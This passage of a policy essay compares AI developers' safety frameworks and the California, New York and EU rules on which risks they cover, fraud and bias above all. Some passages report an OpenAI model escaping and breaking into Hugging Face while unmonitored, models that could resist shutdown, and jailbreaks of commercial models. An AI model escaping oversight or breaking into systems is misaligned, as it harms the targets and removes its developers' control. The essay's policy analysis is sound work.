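Meta's framework includes fraud on a sufficient scale, but OpenAI's has no category for fraud, even though it borrowed the net-new criterion from Meta. The most visible difference between the two frameworks is how they define severity. OpenAI sets numerical minimums, while Meta requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects without giving figures. Meta may also have paid more attention to fraud because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims, though it does not give this as a reason.

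METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

### What developers say about existing law

When their frameworks explain how they chose which risks to cover, neither OpenAI nor Meta gives existing law as a reason for leaving harms out. OpenAI does mention legal controls on nuclear weapons information and equipment, which make the danger hard to study outside a classified setting. On persuasion, OpenAI says it has supported state bills on the provenance of AI content, which would be new law. Meta says catastrophic harms that fail one of its criteria "remain serious" and fall under its other safety and integrity processes. Anthropic and Google also refer to their own policies and practices for other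 risks.

Developers make the argument from existing law elsewhere, mostly when they tell governments what to regulate. Google (2020) advised governments to look first to existing regulators and legal instruments, and gave the example of health agencies judging AI in medical devices. In March 2025, Google's response to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan recommended regulating specific applications by "building upon existing sectoral rules", with new intervention "only where demonstrably necessary".

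Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) most clearly separates the national security risks of frontier AI from the social and economic effects of everyday AI, and it proposes different rules for each. For frontier AI, Google calls for an independent regulatory body, drawing on its experience with its Frontier Safety Framework. For everyday AI, Google starts from the principle that anything "illegal to do without AI" is also illegal with it, so the country does not need AI versions of existing laws.

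That principle would cover fraud, discrimination and defamation. But in the same paper Google asks for a lot of new law. It wants Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated content, and binding rules on how chatbots treat children. It has also supported a national standard against unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. That standard would be unnecessary if existing law dealt adequately with cloned voices.

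Microsoft has taken a similar position. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a news summary of the 2025 submissions, the company supports laws aimed specifically at fraud that uses deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

Anthropic has come close to making the argument. In *The case for targeted regulation*, written in late 2024, it explains why it concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks rather than nearer risks such as deepfakes and child safety. It says it is interested in risks that "aren't well-addressed by regulation today" and that appear in models requiring a great deal of computing power. A reader could infer that the law deals well enough with deepfakes, but Anthropic does not say which of the two conditions deepfakes fail, and it goes on to describe its own work on elections and child safety.

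Anthropic (2026) gives different reasons in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for legislation. It limits the proposed duties to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research because the potential harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term. These reasons resemble OpenAI's criteria and do not include existing law. Anthropic does ask Congress to preserve state statutes and common-law claims (claims under court-developed rules, such as negligence), except in the specific functions that a federal system takes over. Complying with the federal rules would not give a company immunity from state law.

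OpenAI's letters and submissions are more about which government should make the rules. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and called for federal regulation instead. OpenAI (2025) later asked Governor Gavin Newsom to align California's rules with national standards. In the company's submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Participating companies would be protected from liability, including through an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

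Outside groups argue most strongly for relying on existing law. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, told the White House to consider new rules only where "genuine gaps exist" in laws that apply to every technology. In *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open Source Models*, the policy group TechFreedom calls it a myth that AI is unregulated and urges the government to enforce existing laws. Both groups are arguing about legislation, so their statements are weak evidence of why any developer limited its framework.

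Companies' praise for existing law also warrants some suspicion. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a journalist's review of the 2025 submissions, describes "long wishlists of risks they do not want to be liable for". If a company relied on the law to deal with a harm while asking for protection from that law, nobody would be left to deal with the harm. This criticism applies only in part to OpenAI's submission, which sought relief from state rules on frontier models, because exemption from those rules would not necessarily affect a fraud or discrimination claim.

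### Law that acts after the harm

Existing law often takes effect after the harm is done. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a woman to send her savings, the police can look for the scammer, who may be abroad, and a court can order repayment if anyone finds the money. The law is directed mainly at the scammer, and the AI developer may never be part of the case, even though it could have made the fraud harder to commit in the first place.

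Defenders of existing law can reply that it also influences people before any harm occurs. A company that expects to pay damages for a harm has a reason to prevent it, and some regulators act before a product goes on sale, as in Google's example of medical devices. Both arguments hold only if the law applies to the developer, and Google says that AI raises new questions about how to determine intent and assign responsibility under long-established law.

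General-purpose models make this harder. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it made little sense to regulate consumer AI by its uses, because one product can write code, summarise documents or, in principle, help with a catastrophe. Anthropic was defending rules for catastrophic risks, but its argument also applies to fraud. The same model can explain tax forms and write a script for a scam, and no banking or health regulator has an obvious occasion to inspect it before release.

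Developers do not think punishment after the event is enough for the risks in their frameworks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block a release, limited to the same four risks as Anthropic's legislative proposal. In a companion statement, Anthropic says this power should go "beyond what exists in current law".

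If current law provides no way to stop a dangerous model before release, that presumably includes a model that is dangerous because it helps people commit fraud. This gap therefore doesn't by itself justify treating fraud differently from Amodei's four risks. His better reason is that those risks could kill large numbers of people.

### Crimes on both sides of the line

A more basic problem is that biological weapons and computer intrusion are already illegal. A crime remains a crime when someone uses AI to commit it, whether that person is a terrorist or a swindler. If developers left every illegal harm to the courts, none of their frameworks would cover biological weapons, and OpenAI's and Google's would no longer cover cyberattacks.

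The argument would be stronger if it were based on whether the law works rather than whether it exists. The threat of prison may deter someone who wants to get rich, but it has little effect on someone willing to die in an attack. A court can order a swindler to repay $2,000, but hardly any defendant could pay for the damage from an epidemic. On this version of the argument, developers leave fraud to the law because punishment and compensation are useful against it, and they plan for biological attacks because those remedies are not useful against such attacks.

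This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how severe and irreversible the harm is, so existing law adds little as a separate reason. It also does not fit cyberattack very well. Many intruders, like swindlers, want money, and courts can in principle order them to compensate their victims. Yet OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattack and none for fraud. The size of the possible damage explains that difference better than existing law does.

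Existing law has a more distinctive gap where an AI system causes harm on its own. ICLE (2025), a think tank that applies economics to law, urged policymakers to distinguish between harm that AI systems cause autonomously and harm by malicious people who use AI to break existing laws. When a person misuses a model, a court can try to identify the offender and establish their intent, but there may be no offender when a system acts against everyone's instructions. This gap could help explain why frameworks cover loss of control, but not why they cover biological attacks planned by people, since those would still have human offenders.

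## Measurable thresholds that governments can use

Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of conditional promises, which researchers call if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place, and it will delay the model if Y isn't ready. To make such a commitment, a company needs a capability it can describe and a test that shows whether a model has it. Some dangers are much easier to describe and test for in this way than others, which gives developers a practical reason to focus on them.

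Governments may also find these thresholds useful. A legislator who doesn't know whether AI will soon help terrorists build weapons can still require companies to check for that ability and decide beforehand what they will do if they find it.

### Testing for the condition

To meet OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, a risk must have tests that measure a model's capabilities rather than harm already caused, so the company can run them before anyone gets hurt.

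OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before release, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Its biological questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. If the scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside specialists. When it announced version 2, OpenAI described the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations".

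A severe risk can fail this criterion. OpenAI worries about models that could survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown, but keeps this danger among its Research Categories because it considers the threat model too immature. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A company that follows such a rule may be less prepared for dangers it can't test for, even when they are worse than the ones it can. OpenAI's commitment to develop better tests for its Research Categories partly answers this objection, but those categories cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

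The conditional form also works best for abilities that models do not have yet. Any chatbot can already write an insult or give a biased answer, so a commitment that began "if a model can write an insult" would apply to every model on the market. The company might as well drop the condition and state which safeguards its products must have.

### Karnofsky's tests for a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed a way to choose these capabilities, which he calls "tripwires". He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind if-then commitments and had encouraged companies to adopt them. But the five tests that Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out are his own views. He noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they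 arrived at them. In his view, a good tripwire meets these conditions:

1. A model with the capability would plausibly create a risk to society beyond the risks it already faces.
2. Reducing that risk to a low level might require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description of the capability is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
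5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

OpenAI's criteria include nothing like the condition about difficult safeguards. Karnofsky argues that if a company can deal with a risk quickly and cheaply, it can do so as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose and its developer can correct the fault in an afternoon, the developer should simply do so. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for measures that may take long preparation or new research, such as stopping determined thieves from stealing a model's weights.

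This condition excludes fewer harms than it might seem to. Karnofsky counts reliable refusal among the difficult safeguards because, in 2024, users could "jailbreak" commercial models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their rules. The same technique works against rules on fraud and harassment, so a company can't assume that simply telling its model to refuse is enough to deal with those harms.

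For damage, Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He did not quantify either likelihood, but if they were 1 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion in each case. A smaller catastrophe can therefore qualify if it is more likely, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm depends on size alone.

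Karnofsky uses fraud as an example of a harm that might not reach the threshold. He suggests that after the first incidents, banks would spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same kind of AI, and might greatly reduce the danger before losses became large enough to reach it. A few years of rising losses would be good evidence against this prediction.

To make the capability specific, Karnofsky proposes designing a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For a biological weapon, researchers might test whether a model can guide an amateur through an equally difficult but safe task. Most companies in 2024 relied on much easier tests, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing one doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. Karnofsky's earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments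 for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives example figures: an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 per cent. OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" takes much more judgement to apply.

Persuasion is one of Karnofsky's six tripwires, so his tests do not select only weapons, hacking and AI research. He would measure it by the cost of changing one person's vote or opinion. Experimenters could randomly assign volunteers to talk to a canvasser or to an AI model and compare how many changed their voting plans. If canvassers spent $200 for each vote they changed and the model changed votes for $20 each, the model would have made persuasion ten times as cost-effective.

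The risk of fraud is fairly easy to measure. A developer could write a similar tripwire for it, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of a successful scam, and test it by making simulated calls to volunteers. A gradual loss of trust in courts or elections would be much harder to measure, because no experiment on a single model lasts long enough or involves enough people.

### Agreement between people who disagree

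Karnofsky also argues that if-then commitments are politically useful because people who disagree about the risks could still accept them. Suppose one government adviser expects that within a year a model will be able to guide a beginner through building a weapon, and another thinks this will never happen. They would disagree about a law that required expensive safeguards immediately. Both could accept a law that required them only for models with that ability, because the worried adviser would expect it to bring safeguards soon and the sceptic would expect it to cost little more than the tests.

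This works for weapons because almost everyone agrees on what should follow if the condition is met. People usually disagree about which answers are biased and how much it matters, so the two advisers would probably disagree about the test as well. Karnofsky does not discuss bias in this context, but in the Carnegie Endowment paper he accepts that if-then commitments do not suit every risk. He thinks it may be better to monitor for problems and respond to them when harm builds up over many small incidents.

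The compromise is harder to keep once a model meets the condition, because a sceptic who agreed to the rule because it seemed unlikely to matter now faces a costly delay and has a reason to dispute the result. The company has the same reason. In at least one case, though, OpenAI did not use unfinished rules as an excuse to avoid a rating. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. By September 2026 it had not published the update, but it still rated Astra Critical after further tests convinced it that the model could find and exploit new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems largely on its own.

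Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would draw on its policy, and it believes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In *The case for targeted regulation*, it also urged governments to require companies to publish policies like its own.

Karnofsky similarly regards voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation. In September 2024, he imagined that companies would experiment for a year or two, and that industry standards and outside audits would follow. Legislators could then turn the methods that had proved practical into law, perhaps as soon as two years later. He thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

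A company that hopes other countries will copy its policy has some reason to limit it to subjects on which governments already agree. Most governments want to keep nerve agents away from terrorists, but their laws on offensive speech differ greatly. Anthropic wants its policy to be "exportable" but does not connect this aim with its choice of risks, so this argument for the narrow scope is not the company's own.

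### What governments adopted

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model at all. The commitments on thresholds do not list particular dangers, so the companies could still decide which severe risks to include. Karnofsky's complaint about unexplained thresholds came about seven months after the summit.

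California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and comply with it.

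California's legislators adopted the form of the companies' frameworks but set no capability thresholds. Each large developer must define its own and describe how it assesses whether a model has reached them. The state could therefore make if-then commitments compulsory without deciding how to measure a model's skill in biology. This weakens the claim that a risk needs a mature test before governments can require thresholds for it, since legislators could have told developers to define thresholds for fraud too.

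The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same duty to define thresholds. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

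The European Union chose a wider list of risks. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, including the rules on "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers who sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out the last of these.

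Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Examples include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

A systemic risk from this wider list goes through the same main steps as the four specified risks. Under the commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, a signatory analyses each risk it has identified, sets criteria for accepting it, and decides whether to go ahead with the model. Discrimination on a large enough scale could therefore delay a release in Europe. However, the developer identifies the risks itself, and it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk beyond the four it has to assess.

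### The legal bar and OpenAI's

The American laws set a much lower bar for the size of a catastrophe than OpenAI's framework or Karnofsky's tests.

| | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property only | Yes |
| Karnofsky's damage test | No figure | More than $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood | No explicit rule |
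| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its damage threshold is 200 times as high. A chemical attack that killed 300 people with expert-level help from a model would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

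But the laws are narrower in other respects. OpenAI's definition of severe harm can apply to any subject, while California's applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or engages, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. This exclusion is similar to the net-new criterion.

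Theft includes theft by "false pretense", so fraud that an AI system commits on its own could count. The voice-cloning operation described earlier, with 10 million calls a day, would steal about $1.5 billion a year. That exceeds California's threshold, but the money would come from about 730,000 separate thefts of $2,000 each. Unless a court treated the whole operation as one incident, it would not qualify as a catastrophe under the law, even if no human supervised the calls.

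An earlier draft would have covered such a fraud more easily. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a version that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" with more than 100 casualties. Legislators then halved the casualty figure but dropped schemes and courses of conduct. A single incident is easier to recognise and to trace to a particular model, which may make the law easier to apply, but the narrower wording also excludes many harms that accumulate through repetition.

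### Bias and toxicity have measures too

Researchers have measured bias and toxic language for years, so measurability alone can't explain why the frameworks leave them out. In one common bias test, a model reads a short story about two people, such as an old man and a young man, and has to say which was forgetful. The story does not contain the answer, so a model that keeps choosing the old man is relying on a stereotype. To measure toxicity, researchers can give a model thousands of opening phrases and count how often it continues with abuse. OpenAI studies how to prevent bias in its products, but does so outside the Preparedness Framework.

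A developer can reply that it can't use these measurements to decide when to stop a release. Suppose a new model gives stereotyped answers to 6 per cent of the questions, and the model it would replace gives them to 9 per cent. Blocking the new model would leave customers with the more biased one. The harm also depends on what customers do with the model. The same tendency matters much more when the model sorts job applications than when it helps someone plan a holiday.

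Regulators have set numerical limits for discrimination. Under American federal guidelines from 1978, officials generally treated a hiring procedure as suspect if it selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer's software accepted 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate would be 70 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent limit. But the limit applies to one employer's procedure, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance how every employer will use it. Discrimination can therefore have a clear limit in a particular use without having one for the model as a whole.

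Biological thresholds have no obvious stopping point either, which weakens the reply. A model's help to beginners can increase gradually from one version to the next, and Karnofsky's 10 per cent chance of success is only an illustration. Someone has to pick a level and accept that it may be wrong. A company could do the same for toxic language, for example by refusing to release any model that abused users in more than one in 100,000 ordinary conversations. If the company thinks abuse at that rate doesn't justify a delay, it is objecting that the harm isn't severe enough, rather than that it can't be measured.

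Developers also keep some risks in their frameworks even when they cannot measure them well. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic kept the risk in its framework, and had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

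The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model shows how a conditional safeguard can fail when a company misjudges whether the condition is met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at or above a set level of general capability. The rule is still conditional, but OpenAI no longer has to predict which model will try to break into something.

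Governments have acted on bias without a release threshold. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and presents the RAISE Act as an exception. This counts against the idea that only catastrophic risks are clear enough for legislators. It also gives developers a reasonable defence for treating catastrophic risks separately, since they were offering governments a method for dangers that few existing AI laws covered.

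### Legislators and companies drawing on each other

The agreement between company frameworks and American law is partly circular. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators describe major developers' voluntary frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the law should make compulsory and more consistent. They define a frontier AI framework as a set of procedures for catastrophic risks, and require developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". New York's legislators repeat the finding almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two states require identical frameworks.

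METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that need a framework. It draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's comparison of existing company policies, so a new developer that used it would inherit many of the choices earlier developers had made.

These laws can in turn influence the companies, because OpenAI's process for choosing risks takes account of "relevant legal and policy mandates". A developer could choose a narrow scope, see legislators adopt it as good practice, and then cite the law as a reason to keep it. The laws cannot explain the original choice, since Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks two years before SB 53 passed. They are also weak evidence that the choice was right, since the two states may name much the same dangers as the companies because their legislators started from the companies'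 frameworks, rather than reaching the same view independently.

However, legislators also departed from the companies' frameworks. California's drew on a state working group and a report to the governor as well, and their casualty figure is far below OpenAI's. The EU added risks to fundamental rights and other risks to society. These differences are better evidence of what governments wanted than the similarities are, and most of them, with the exception of California's single-incident rule, lower the threshold or widen the range of harms covered.

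The narrow scope may now be harder to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

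## Keeping the frameworks short and focused

Developers could write thresholds for fraud and bias, since researchers can measure both, but they might leave them out because a longer framework is harder to run. The danger is scope creep, in which a policy gradually takes on tasks beyond its original purpose until the people responsible for it can no longer do its main task well.

Among the developers, Anthropic comes closest to making this argument in its own framework. It says its RSP is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it does not want to "expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic is explaining here why it doesn't add every legal requirement to the RSP. For less severe harms, a separate sentence refers readers to its other policies, so applying the argument from focus to those harms extends what Anthropic says.

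OpenAI keeps its list short because it believes that only a "limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. If that is right, it loses nothing by leaving other risks off. The first version of the framework, from 2023, came closer to describing a trade-off. OpenAI intended to "go deep" in its chosen categories, testing for the worst cases, while it watched for other risks through broader monitoring. When it announced version 2, OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

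### What one more category would involve

Suppose OpenAI made large-scale fraud a Tracked Category. Its rules would require the following work.

| Step | What OpenAI would have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe how a model could cause severe harm through fraud, and get the Safety Advisory Group's approval | Once, with updates |
| Thresholds | Define High and Critical levels of ability | Once, with updates |
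| Automated tests | Build tests, choose the scores that would suggest a threshold, and run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses | Every covered release |
| Capabilities Report | Give the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a deeper study | Every covered release |
| Safeguards Report | List each route to the harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work and the risk that remains | When a model reaches a threshold |
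| Decision | The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and top management decides | Every covered release |

A thorough analysis of a single danger can be very long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the assessment of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings runs from page 17 to past page 80. It rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and each claim needs its own evidence. An assessment of fraud could probably be shorter, because criminals leave victims and bank records as evidence.

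Developers also have to maintain their thresholds. Anthropic revised the RSP four times between April and July 2026, and three of the revisions changed a capability threshold. It reworked the threshold for automated research twice and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Covering fraud might require more work at the start than covering biology did. In April 2025, OpenAI could still report that, even without safeguards, its models were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks, so its main task was to keep testing them. Models can already write scam messages and hold convincing conversations. If OpenAI set its fraud threshold at a level its models had already reached, it would need a Safeguards Report immediately.

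### Why frequent releases multiply the work

OpenAI observed in version 2 of its framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has to test every frontier model it plans to release externally. It also has to test an existing model if it changes how people can use the model so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights.

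The framework gives no figures for staff time, so the ones in this example are invented. If testing one category takes 30 working days per release, a company with three categories and four releases a year spends 360 working days a year on testing. With twelve releases, it spends 1,080. Adding a fourth category would take another 120 days a year with four releases, or 360 with twelve.

An extra category could also increase the number of releases that need testing. OpenAI's framework applies when a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers. For example, a more realistic voice feature would hardly affect the risk from biological weapons but might greatly increase the risk of fraud.

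OpenAI uses automation to keep up with frequent releases. If automated tests reduced the work in the example to 5 days per release, and the company added one 100-day study each year, the fourth category would take 160 days at twelve releases, less than one full-time job, instead of 360. OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse many from earlier ones. Identity checks and account bans, which it lists among its possible safeguards against malicious users, would work against swindlers as well as terrorists.

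Staff time for testing is therefore a weak reason for a large company to refuse one more category, though it is a better reason to refuse twenty. Specialist engineers and senior managers are harder to add than testing staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to move research work into more secure computing environments. Even with OpenAI's money, a significant number of tasks involving its Astra model were still waiting in August 2026, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first.

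A defender of the narrow scope could also argue that it helps serious warnings keep their authority, though neither company makes this point in its framework. If the Safety Advisory Group spent most of its meetings on routine fraud and offensive language, its members and the executives they advise might start to treat a warning about a pathogen as just another agenda item.

Anthropic has described how workload affected the quality of its testing. Until October 2024, its policy required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this schedule forced teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. Although this problem came from the frequency of testing rather than the number of risks covered, adding risk categories would put the same kind of pressure on the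 same people unless the company hired more of them.

A company that narrows its focus may focus on the wrong things. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most risky, mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and it widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz accepts the lower priority that OpenAI gave nuclear risks in version 2 because "prioritization is important", but he strongly objects to its decision in the same version to stop tracking autonomous replication, which he thinks is approaching quickly.

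### A second document for the law

New laws could have forced the companies to expand their frameworks. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The RSP remains Anthropic's voluntary policy and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

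OpenAI (2026) announced its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May. It defines the worst harms using the figures in California's law, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps its own, much higher figures. The company's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework.

Because the compliance document is separate from the framework, lawyers can amend it when a legislature changes a definition without revisiting the thresholds that researchers use in their tests. The separation also lets a company take a stricter or more experimental approach in its own framework than any law requires.

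But having a second document weakens the workload argument. Anthropic has to assess cyberattack and nuclear threats for its compliance framework whether or not the RSP has thresholds for them, and OpenAI has to consider harmful manipulation for the European code. So leaving a risk out of the main framework saves only the work that the second document does not require.

The second document can also have more legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, and OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The Preparedness Framework, which covers fewer risks, remains voluntary. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

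The wider document, however, contains very little on manipulation. The Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers of danger each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Without tiers, staff can't learn from the document what a model would have to be able to do before OpenAI required stronger protection.

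### Whether a narrow scope kept Anthropic's promises firm

A company might be able to make stronger promises if they cover fewer risks. Anthropic's experience is a good test of this, because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had covered only catastrophic risks since 2023.

Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, but still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters, access controls and security measures. More demanding measures became recommendations for the industry, including a security standard meant to stop government-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights.

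Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than many people believed. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the framework let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

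Version 3.0 replaced the clause with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay development until its own protections are at least as good. Otherwise, it may delay development but doesn't promise to.

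Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem among competing developers. GovAI also points to the company's incentive under the old policy not to find that a model had passed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then and led the development of version 3.0, has said, speaking for himself, that the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to build defences against government-backed thieves in that time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or business restrictions that would amount to one. He argues that a policy works best when it sets ambitious but achievable targets, because staff then plan to meet them instead of arguing about what the words require.

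Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky blames the weaker promises on the number of risks in the policy. The pressure came from competitors and from the cost of protecting against one kind of attacker. The policy's narrow scope did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its promises in version 3.0, which also removed nuclear and radiological threats. Anthropic had relaxed parts of the policy earlier, too. In May 2025, for example, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

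Karnofsky offers some evidence that focus helps. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without something like the RSP. The work needed cooperation from production engineers, staff who handled customers' complaints about blocked requests, and companies that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms. A clear goal on a few subjects gave them all the same priority. Karnofsky's account is first-hand, though he helped create the policy. He is also unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he asks whether strong protection on a few subjects is better than moderate protection on many.

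GovAI's analysis gives the views of its two writers, who were negative at first and became more favourable. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted more criticism than a candid report. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. But they valued the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals.

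Anthropic has since met one of those goals early. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026. This shows that a nonbinding goal can get results, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

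GovAI's writers also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more on this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the speed of AI development. The following month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation.

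### Evidence that a wider framework is weaker

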